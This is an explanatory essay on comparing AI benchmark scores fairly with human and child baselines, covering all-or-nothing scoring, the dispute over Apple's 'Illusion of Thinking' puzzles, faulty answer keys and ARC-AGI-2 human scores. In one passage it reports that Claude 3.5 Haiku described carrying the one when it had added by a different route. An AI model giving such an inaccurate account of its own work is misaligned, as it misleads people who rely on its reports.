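# How to compare AI benchmark performance fairly with human learners

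## What is compared when a model's score is set beside a person's?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A score such as 72% means little unless you know how hard the tasks are, so researchers often compare it with people's scores on the same tasks. Those people have mostly been adults. Some studies now test children too, and the public then tends to hear the result as an age, for example that a model reasons below the level of a six-year-old.

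A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks as the model. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers present one and 305 do not. Readers need to know who produced a baseline and how. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for model evaluations, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between their test and the model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and models the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools.

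### From answers to a score

The tester gives the model each task, scores its answer against a key and averages the scores over the tasks. The result depends heavily on whether partly right answers earn credit. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if every part of a task is right, so a child who gets four out of five steps right scores zero, the same as a child who gets none right.

The answer key can also be doubtful when a benchmark tests social judgment rather than arithmetic. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, humour, moral judgment and other people's beliefs. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, where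 guessing would give 50%. A score of 95% on that benchmark would show that a model agrees with whoever wrote the key, not that it recognises support better than people do.

### How a model and a child come to the test

A language model gets its abilities from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Further rounds of training then shape how it answers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, is also trained on images. During testing, the internal numbers normally stay fixed. The tester sends a prompt containing the instructions, the task and perhaps a few solved examples, and the model returns an answer. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or "in-context", that is, from the prompt. Earlier test items don't affect how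 the model answers later ones unless someone includes them in the prompt.

A model often also runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, and Burnell and colleagues liken attributing that difference to the model to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because she was given a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, since that is what people use, but then the human participants should get the same tools.

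A model's training data may contain test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. This can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test sets that developers keep private.

A child, by contrast, has spent years looking at things, handling them and talking with people about them, and very little of that time involved anything like the test. An adult sits with her, explains what to do, probably runs a practice item, and may repeat the question if she looks puzzled. She also gets bored. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without fatigue, while an adult driver watching for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else she knows about how pedestrians behave.

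### Level, process and learning

People use the same pair of scores to support three different claims. The level claim is that the model does the task as well as the person, the process claim is that it does the task in the same way, and the learning claim is that it learns the task as easily.

If an eight-year-old and a model each take a test of fifty two-digit sums and each get 45 right, they perform at the same level, at least for sums of this kind.

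The child's five wrong answers are all ten too small, and all come from sums in which she had to carry. For 27 + 48, for example, she wrote 65. Suppose the model doesn't add but looks up each answer in a table of memorized sums, a few of which are wrong. Such a table can cover the whole test because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. If both are then given 236 + 459, the child can extend her method by one column, but the model's table has no entry, so the process claim fails.

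Suppose also that the child went from single-digit sums to her 45 in three weeks and about 300 practice sums, and that the model's training data contained each of the 8,100 sums many times. Then the equal scores don't support the learning claim either. Comparing learning would require recording how the scores rose with practice, preferably on something new to both, such as an invented arithmetic operation.

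Real models do not divide neatly into tables and adders. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines small models built only for arithmetic (a transformer is the type of network behind today's language models) and finds that they do compute a carry digit by digit, much as a schoolchild does. For a large general model the answer was different. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One path of computation produced a rough estimate of the sum, a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. So a right answer does not settle the process claim, and neither does the model's own explanation. (Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction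 of the model's computation, even on short prompts.)

A model can also follow the same steps as a person without having learned them in the same way. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), small models learned addition more easily when they wrote the last digit of the answer first, as people do on paper. Each new digit then depends only on the two digits above it and the carry. But the models still didn't learn as children do. Their scores jumped from failure to perfect three-digit addition, which a test given only at the end of training would not have shown.

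How much the process claim matters depends on what one wants to know. Ying and colleagues separate "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's errors, doubts and disagreements. Human-level accuracy is enough for someone choosing a bookkeeping program, but someone who hopes to learn about children's minds from a model needs it to work in a similar way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that a model can be competent even if its process is unfamiliar. A general method of adding is competent even if no human has ever added that way, whereas a lookup table is not, because it cannot deal with new cases.

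Psychologists have more exact ways to describe a test-taker's level than a percentage. An age equivalent is the age at which the typical child obtains a given test score. Item response theory models place test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, so that it matters which items are answered correctly, not only how many. Using either method to compare a person with a machine depends on measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. The fifty sums violate this condition because they measured carrying in the child and recall in the table. The usual quantity for the learning claim is sample efficiency, or how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

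### Performance and competence

A score records performance, which is what a test-taker does on a given occasion. Most people who quote a score want to know about competence, the underlying ability that the test should reveal. A fluent speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday", for example, still knows the past tense of "swim". Linguists and psychologists have used these two terms since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965.

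Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence, and that developmental psychology shows how to use it. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they might know this and simply be unable to keep hold of the toys. Psychologists tested infants' knowledge without requiring them to use their hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but their poor motor control had hidden this knowledge.

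The same care can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, a failure his vocal tract could not explain.

A language model's performance can also overstate or understate its competence. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who cheats with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. Contamination inflates a model's score as cheating inflates a student's. A model can also fail despite having the ability being tested, because of auxiliary task demands, which are what a test requires beyond that ability, such as understanding the instructions or the answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),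 a textbook, gives the example of a model that has not been trained to answer questions. It may be unable to reply in the form that a false-belief test requires, yet show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of the story.

### Firestone's three proposals

Firestone draws on studies of image recognition for three ways to make a test fairer. Those studies tested image classifiers from the 2010s, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

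His first proposal is to give machines the same limits as humans. A classifier receives every detail of an image file, while the human eye blurs much of the picture. This difference may help explain why tiny changes that a person can't see can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Many researchers take such errors as proof that machine vision works quite differently from ours. To give the networks a similar limit, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) placed a model of the human retina in front of them and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes that worked also made the cat look somewhat doglike to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call it a dog.

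Researchers can also test people under a machine's constraints. Image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people the same patterns and let them choose only among labels from the network's list. People picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

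Equal conditions are sometimes unfair, and the remedy is to align the tasks. A rat will work for water and a child for stickers, so we would learn nothing about the rat from an experiment on reward that paid both in dollars. In one vision example, experimenters tested people to find small patches of photographs that were still recognisable, such as a patch of an aeroplane showing the cockpit and a wheel. People failed abruptly when the patches got any smaller, while networks declined gradually on the same patches. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) selected patches by testing the network instead, and its accuracy then dropped as sharply as people's had.

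Today's vision-language models answer in free text, so the excuse that a model is limited to a fixed list of labels no longer applies to them. But the method used in each case still applies. Researchers identified a constraint, changed it, and checked whether the difference between human and machine shrank.

### When an excuse counts

Competence can't be observed directly, so someone defending a model or a child can attribute any failure to performance alone, by saying that the prompt was clumsy, the picture was too small, or the child was tired. Such an excuse is credible only if it predicts which change to the test will remove the failure, and someone then tests that prediction by making the change.

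Firestone concludes that one gap between people and neural networks probably reflected a real difference in ability, for the networks tested. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still guessing after a million. The experimenters had ruled out poor visual acuity as the cause. A shortage of labels could not explain the gap either, because people and networks had the same two. The task also hardly favours humans, since ducklings can do something similar.

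The difference was narrower than it looked, though. Kim and colleagues had inferred that networks in which signals run only from input to output are fundamentally unable to do such visual reasoning. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary for it, and Firestone describes their solution as inefficient and brute-force. This weakened the claim about level of performance, but the difference in learning, between six examples and a million, remained.

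Millière and Rathkopf state two conditions for excusing a low score because of a demand of the task. The demand must actually lower performance, and it must be independent of the ability being tested. A dispute over letter puzzles shows that the second condition can be the harder one to settle. In one such puzzle, the solver must say what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models solved these puzzles at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code.

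This excuse is reasonable because it can be tested. If it is right, the model should stop failing once it has a way to count. If the scores stay low, the excuse is wrong. If they recover, a critic can still object that keeping one's place in an unfamiliar order is part of what the puzzle was meant to test. Running the experiment again can't settle that objection, so the researchers have to define the ability they are testing beforehand.

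*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard in tests of grammar, in which researchers may dismiss human mistakes as slips of performance yet expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before they credit it with competence. The explanation for human mistakes should be tested too. If a child's wrong answers are only slips, a shorter sentence or a second try should remove them.

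## Does requiring a perfect or complete result misjudge progress?

Alan Turing raised this question in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed but nobody had yet built. Near the end, he addressed an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine and asked for "fair play" for machines when people test their intelligence.

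The objection came from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can tell of every formula whether the system's rules can prove it. A machine built for that job must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician would not stop there. He would look for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to reach a decision. The machine therefore seems to lack something that the mathematician has. Turing's reply has five steps:

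1. The theorem concerns a machine that must never give a wrong answer. Such a machine has to leave some formulas undecided.
2. A machine need not work that way. Its builders could let it answer every time, at the price of occasional errors.
3. The mathematician makes errors too, especially when he tries out new techniques.
4. People overlook his blunders and give him another chance, but they would probably show the machine no mercy.
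5. The objection therefore sets a machine that may not err against a person who may. If both may err, the theorem gives no reason to expect the machine to do worse.

Turing therefore concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine may show when it isn't expected to be infallible.

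Philosophers still dispute the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing had accepted before the war that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. After the war he held that they are sometimes mistaken, so their insight doesn't prove a power beyond computation. Roger Penrose has since argued that human errors don't matter to the question, and Martin Davis has defended Turing against him.

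Turing's argument applies to problems that have no reliable method, where anyone who makes progress will also make mistakes. It doesn't excuse errors in long addition, because children learn a reliable method for that. Nor does it make errors a sign of intelligence. When a model is compared with a child, the argument supports giving both the same allowances. If the child gets a second try, or the tester ignores the child's slips, the model should be treated the same way.

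### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Most benchmark tasks do have a safe method, and for these the problem with requiring a perfect result is arithmetical. If a task has k steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error makes the whole task fail, then the chance of success is p^k.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how severe it is to require a perfect or complete result. The puzzle starts with discs stacked on the first of three pegs, from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023.

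| Chance that each move is right | Average number of wrong moves in 1,023 | Chance that all 1,023 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.999 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 90% |

A solver needs to get about 99.93% of moves right to have an even chance of finishing the puzzle. If a model gets 99% of its moves right and a person gets 99.9% right, you would hardly notice the difference by watching them for a minute, but the person would finish the puzzle about ten thousand times as often.

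*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a language model can finish. Pessimists draw the opposite lesson, that errors must ruin any long piece of work by a model. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task that a model finishes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model therefore has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. That gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long, but on a test of single steps it would look as if progress were running out.

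Both readings assume that no error can be repaired, but in practice a solver may notice a mistake and undo it. If a solver with 99% accuracy corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only one move in a thousand stays wrong, and its chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle rises from 0.003% to 36%. The effect of an error also depends on the rules. A legal but pointless move in the Tower of Hanoi only lengthens the solution, whereas an illegal move in a submitted list ends the attempt. A child using wooden discs can see an illegal move and put the disc back, but a model that must submit all 1,023 moves as one list gets no such feedback.

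Steps may also depend on each other in the opposite way, with one error making the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this too, and their result is relevant to a dispute described below.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Four models of increasing size, for example, might get each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Their accuracy per digit improves steadily, but they get the whole answer right 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the whole-answer scores might report that the two smaller models lacked an ability that appeared in the third.

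*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored at chance and models past a certain size scored far above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might have produced these jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes their argument, exact-match scores jumped while the probability that the models assigned to the correct text rose smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that a curve such as x^n looks like a jump if researchers test only a few models along it. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in networks trained on vision tasks.

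This did not settle the matter. The 2022 paper had already rescored three of its tasks with measures that give credit for partly matching text, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at different points in their training. It compared accuracy with two smoother measures, including the probability the model assigned to the right option. All three began to improve only when the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, still show abrupt changes in performance when the metric is changed. Another overview, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concludes that the answer depends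 on the task.

A jump in an exact-match score is weak evidence of a sudden change in ability until someone has rescored the same answers with partial credit. If the jump remains, it is stronger evidence. Rescoring needs no new test, and it works equally well on a child's written work.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The all-or-nothing scoring in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), led to a public argument about whether models can reason. The study tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of swapping red and blue checkers along a line, a block-stacking puzzle, and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless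 his own agent is there. For each puzzle and size, the researchers collected 25 answers per model, allowing up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) for each answer. A simulator checked every move, and an answer counted only if all its moves were legal and the last one reached the goal.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight discs. Close to collapse, the reasoning models wrote less working, though they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the prompt gave them the solution procedure and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

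Within days Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, answered that the collapse came from the test. He made three main points:

- A full list of moves for a large tower runs into the limit on output, and models sometimes broke off with a remark that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
- The river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the models got zero for failing to do the impossible.
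- When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens.

The second point is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across. The first point has some independent support. The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a partial replication in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with nine or more discs, wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list of moves without working them out. That would explain why the reasoning got shorter.

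But Lawsen's reply had serious faults of its own. Its first version assumed that models must write out the whole list again at every step of their working, which put the limit at six or seven discs, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At the corrected figure of about ten tokens per move, the limit is 12 or 13 discs, and Lawsen conceded that most models had failed well before it. He then argued that they stop early by choice, which is harder to test. He also admitted that he had run too few trials of the program-writing task for firm statistics. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes his dismay that readers had missed the satire. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who took Apple's side, dismissed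 the reply as error-ridden in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, and he was right about the errors. But whatever Lawsen's intent, his point about the impossible puzzles still holds.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 discs, but they defended the rest. They said that with ten discs, the first wrong move usually came within the first hundred or so of the 1,023 moves required, and with eight discs, around the fortieth of 255. An output limit could not explain such early errors. They also removed the randomness from one model's choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed.

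These replies show that the output limit can't fully explain the failures. They don't show that reasoning broke down, because p^k predicts early errors. A solver with 99% accuracy per move makes its first error by move 69 in half of its attempts, however long the puzzle is. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and none with nine discs. A steady accuracy of 99.3% per move would give 18% success on the 255 moves needed for eight discs and only about 3% on the 511 needed for nine. Such a solver would have a more than 40% chance of failing 25 nine-disc attempts in a row. The apparently sudden failure at nine discs may therefore be a gradual decline measured with a small sample.

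Later figures fit this reading fairly well. A table in *Lost in Context* (2026) gives the share of towers that five models solved at each size. Here are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the per-move accuracy that p^k would require for each:

| Discs | Moves in the shortest solution | Towers solved | Per-move accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% | no errors |
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 99.94% |
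| 7 | 127 | 82% | 99.84% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 99.77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 99.82% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 99.90% |

The share of solved towers falls from 96% to 2%, while the implied accuracy per move (last column) never drops below 99.7%. That accuracy is only an average, though. The model could also get the same scores by following the procedure perfectly in a few attempts and giving up or guessing in the others. Distinguishing this from a small, steady error rate requires looking at the moves.

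Shojaee and colleagues have a better argument based on the river crossing puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed the crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. A fixed error rate per move can't explain why the shorter task is harder. Lawsen replies that length is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require search. That may well be true, but it would mean the model failed at finding a plan, which is what most people mean by reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such crossings in training.

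### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

The puzzles mix planning with execution, and Sinha and colleagues tried to separate the two. They gave models a small dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it tested only whether the model could carry out the steps.

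All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on single turns also fell as it went on, so p was not constant. To find out why, the experimenters planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually get better at a routine with practice, though the study did not test any people.

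Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect and managed far longer tasks in a single turn. With the threshold set at 80% correct, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three are 2025 models that now have successors.

This helps to explain why giving the models the solution procedure did not improve their results in Apple's test. If a model already knows the procedure but fails to carry it out, telling it the procedure again should change nothing. Shojaee and colleagues would answer that following a procedure reliably is part of reasoning, and they compare asking for a program to a student wanting software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The short program for the Tower of Hanoi is also in many textbooks, so a model may have recalled it. Lawsen's test therefore shows that the models could produce the method, and the Apple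 test shows that they could not apply it by hand for hundreds of moves. These findings conflict only if each side counts only the ability it tested as "reasoning". Sinha and colleagues make a narrower claim, and they note that their task is artificial and that their measure gives no credit to a model that corrects itself.

Nobody in this exchange tested people on the same puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues, Lawsen, and Sinha and colleagues all ran only models. The nearest thing to a human baseline is a remark in the essay on generalizable reasoning, whose author says he could almost certainly not write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a script instead. This is a guess about one person, but it illustrates that every human solver has a "collapse" point too. Without knowing where that point is, we can't tell whether people would succeed at the eight or nine discs where these models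 fail.

Later experimenters can at least avoid impossible puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and tested puzzles of up to eight discs, the number at which Shojaee and colleagues had reported an almost complete collapse.

### When nobody can score 100%

Errors in the test itself are common, and the impossible river crossings are an extreme case. If the answer key is wrong on some items, a test-taker who makes no mistakes is marked wrong on exactly those items, and could score 100% only by making the same mistakes as the key.

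Two well-known benchmarks were found in 2026 to have this problem on a large scale. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair 500 real software faults, and automatic tests accept or reject each repair. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI published an audit in February of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An expert programmer whose repairs all worked could therefore score well below 100%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model may have gained some of its last few points by remembering a repair that the faulty test accepts. A higher score would then be no sign of better programming.

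Specialists wrote the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, but some still contained errors. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The gap between an earlier score and 100% was therefore not a reliable measure of how far a model was from perfect performance.

### Where to put the bar

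A tester who doesn't require perfection still has to choose a success rate, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In the table above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves up to five discs (31 moves) if it must succeed every time, seven (127 moves) if it must succeed at least 80% of the time, and eight (255 moves) if it must succeed at least half the time.

The effect is larger on realistic work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports "time horizons". A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate, in late 2025, was a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A headline writer could call the same model able to do half a day's work or half an hour's. (METR's revised task set of January 2026, described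 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, moved the first figure to 320 minutes, and newer models have longer horizons.)

A constant rate of slips would not produce so wide a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Under p^k, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, which here would be roughly an hour and a half. The measured 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon. Tasks that take people equally long differ in how hard they are for a model, so it fails some short ones and completes some long ones. Showing this variation takes a curve of success rate against task length rather than a single threshold.

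### The case for demanding perfection

There are good reasons to insist on a very high score. If an office has a model process a thousand invoices a day at 99% accuracy, ten will be wrong, and unless the office knows which ten, someone has to check them all. This is true even if the errors are forgivable. The office manager needs to know how likely the whole batch is to be correct, which p^k describes and partial credit would hide.

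Errors on easy items can also reveal ability. The child in the earlier example who got 45 out of 50 sums right lacked one skill, carrying, and her five errors showed this better than her 45 right answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures in models. They argue that errors in answer keys had hidden these failures. When every leading model scores around 95% on a test with a faulty key, people can easily blame the key for the missing 5% and consider the test solved. The researchers reviewed examples from fifteen popular benchmarks, corrected or removed the doubtful ones, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

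A model that had the ability should have scored 100%, or very nearly, on these cleaned sets. The leading models of early 2025 fell short of that. They still failed some word problems from primary-school mathematics, and they failed consistently on certain kinds of problem. A second try usually fixes a slip but not a gap in ability, so a model that gets a question wrong in nearly every try, and gets similar ones wrong too, probably has such a gap.

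So faulty keys don't refute the demand for perfection. They show that the demand makes sense only after someone has repaired the test.

### Matching the score to the claim

Claims about reliability require a near-perfect score, and even a perfect one may not be enough. A model that gets 3% of items wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering all the items on a hundred-item test correctly. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about three thousand items without an error, and most benchmarks are far too small for this. The same caution applies to people, and a benchmark's reported human score of 100% may belong to a panel rather than to any one person.

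A claim that a model has a general method, such as addition or the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, does not require proof that the model never errs. A person who knows how to add will still slip in a sum with forty digits. If the model has the method, its success should decline gradually as problems get longer, at a rate that its per-step accuracy can explain, and its errors should look like slips. A sudden drop that persists over a fair number of attempts, or an error that recurs on every item of one kind, is evidence against the claim.

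All-or-nothing scoring is the worst choice for claims about progress, because it gives zero to everyone below a high threshold. If the test is whether a model finishes a game of Pokémon, a run that ends just before the last battle scores the same as one that never leaves the first town. Partial credit fixes this, but the tester has to decide what deserves credit. Sinha and colleagues count a step as right if it follows correctly from the total before it, even if that total was wrong. By that measure, a solver that makes a single mistake, at move 40 of 1,023, loses almost nothing. If only the moves before the first error count, the same solver gets credit for 39. The first score measures how well the solver carries out a single step, and the second how far one could trust it to work alone.

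A third possibility is to score milestones, where a task has natural ones. In the shortest solution to the ten-disc tower, the largest disc moves only once, at move 512, after the solver has stacked the other nine on the middle peg. Reaching that point is a real achievement, and a tester can recognise it without grading every move. When a task has no natural milestones, people are tempted to invent them, and a milestone chosen after seeing the results will tend to favour one side.

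A comparison with children needs the share of towers that both they and the model solve at each size. Everyone would start with two discs, add one disc at a time, and get the same number of retries. When the results are plotted, the curves may cross. Children might occasionally fail with three discs, where a model never does, yet their success rate might fall more slowly as discs are added, or the reverse. Which of them ranks ahead would then depend on the success rate required.

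## Which people should a model be compared with?

Which children take part matters as much as the success rate, because people's scores vary widely on almost any useful test. One example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that AI developers use as a benchmark. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports an average human score of 80.1% on 75 such puzzles, with a range from 13.7% to 100%. A model that solved half of the puzzles would score well above some people but below most.

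"Human level" has no meaning unless a group and a statistic are specified. The group might be schoolchildren, adults who have never seen the task, or specialists. The statistic might be the average score, the best individual's score, or the score of a panel that gets credit for a task if enough of its members solve it.

### The human scores for ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. In the launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the average test-taker scored 60% and a panel of "at least 2 humans" scored 100%.

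*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the live tests behind these figures. The researchers sat 407 volunteers at computers in a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. The volunteers made 13,405 attempts, 62% of which succeeded. The researchers then kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two tries. According to ARC Prize's summary of the study, also titled *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), nine or ten people had tried each puzzle on average.

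The same volunteers yield quite different "human" scores, depending on what one counts:

| What is counted | Human score |
|---|---|
| All attempts, including those on puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| All attempts pooled, as reported after the selection | 66% |
| Selected puzzles, averaged puzzle by puzzle | 75% |
| Panel average in the launch announcement | 60% |
| Hidden puzzles used to score models (an outside estimate) | 53% or less |
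| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

The outside estimate comes from the essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*. Its author read from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people had solved each of the 120 hidden puzzles, which is at most 53% of nine or ten people. The author suspects that the 75% comes mainly from the public training puzzles, which are easier.

### How a panel reaches 100%

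Suppose nine people try a puzzle and each independently has a 60% chance of solving it. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.4^9, or 0.03%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4^8, or 0.35%. At least two people therefore solve it 99.6% of the time. If a panel gets credit whenever at least two of its nine members solve a puzzle, it would get nearly full marks on a test where each member scores 60%.

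The assumption of independence fails for real puzzles because some are harder than others. One person's failure suggests that the puzzle is hard, so the next person will probably fail too. If everyone had a 95% chance on half of the puzzles and a 25% chance on the other half, the average would still be 60%. But only 70% of the hard puzzles would be solved by at least two of the nine people, and the panel's score would fall to 85%.

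Something like this happened in the ARC-AGI-2 trials, where volunteers tried 1,417 puzzles. If the puzzles had all been equally hard, only about five would have had fewer than two solvers, but by the essay's count over 300 did. Part of the difference arises because fewer than nine people tried some of the puzzles. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives an extreme example from a similar benchmark. Only one of six undergraduates solved a puzzle based on Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

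The panel still scores 100% on ARC-AGI-2 because the researchers removed the puzzles it fell short on. Any set of volunteers would have scored 100% under this rule for admitting puzzles. The rule also lets in some puzzles by luck, as the essay points out. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will. About a third of the puzzles also had more than one test grid, and anyone who got just one of these grids right counted as a solver when puzzles were admitted.

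The first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, had a different kind of human score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried its hidden puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved them all. The essay takes the 98% on the public leaderboard to be one of these two scores. The new version's puzzles are harder for people, but scores of 98% for the old version and 100% for the new one make them look slightly easier. The two testers were also probably not typical. In a larger study, *H-ARC* (2024), crowd workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers tried each puzzle, and at least one of them succeeded on 98.8% of the puzzles.

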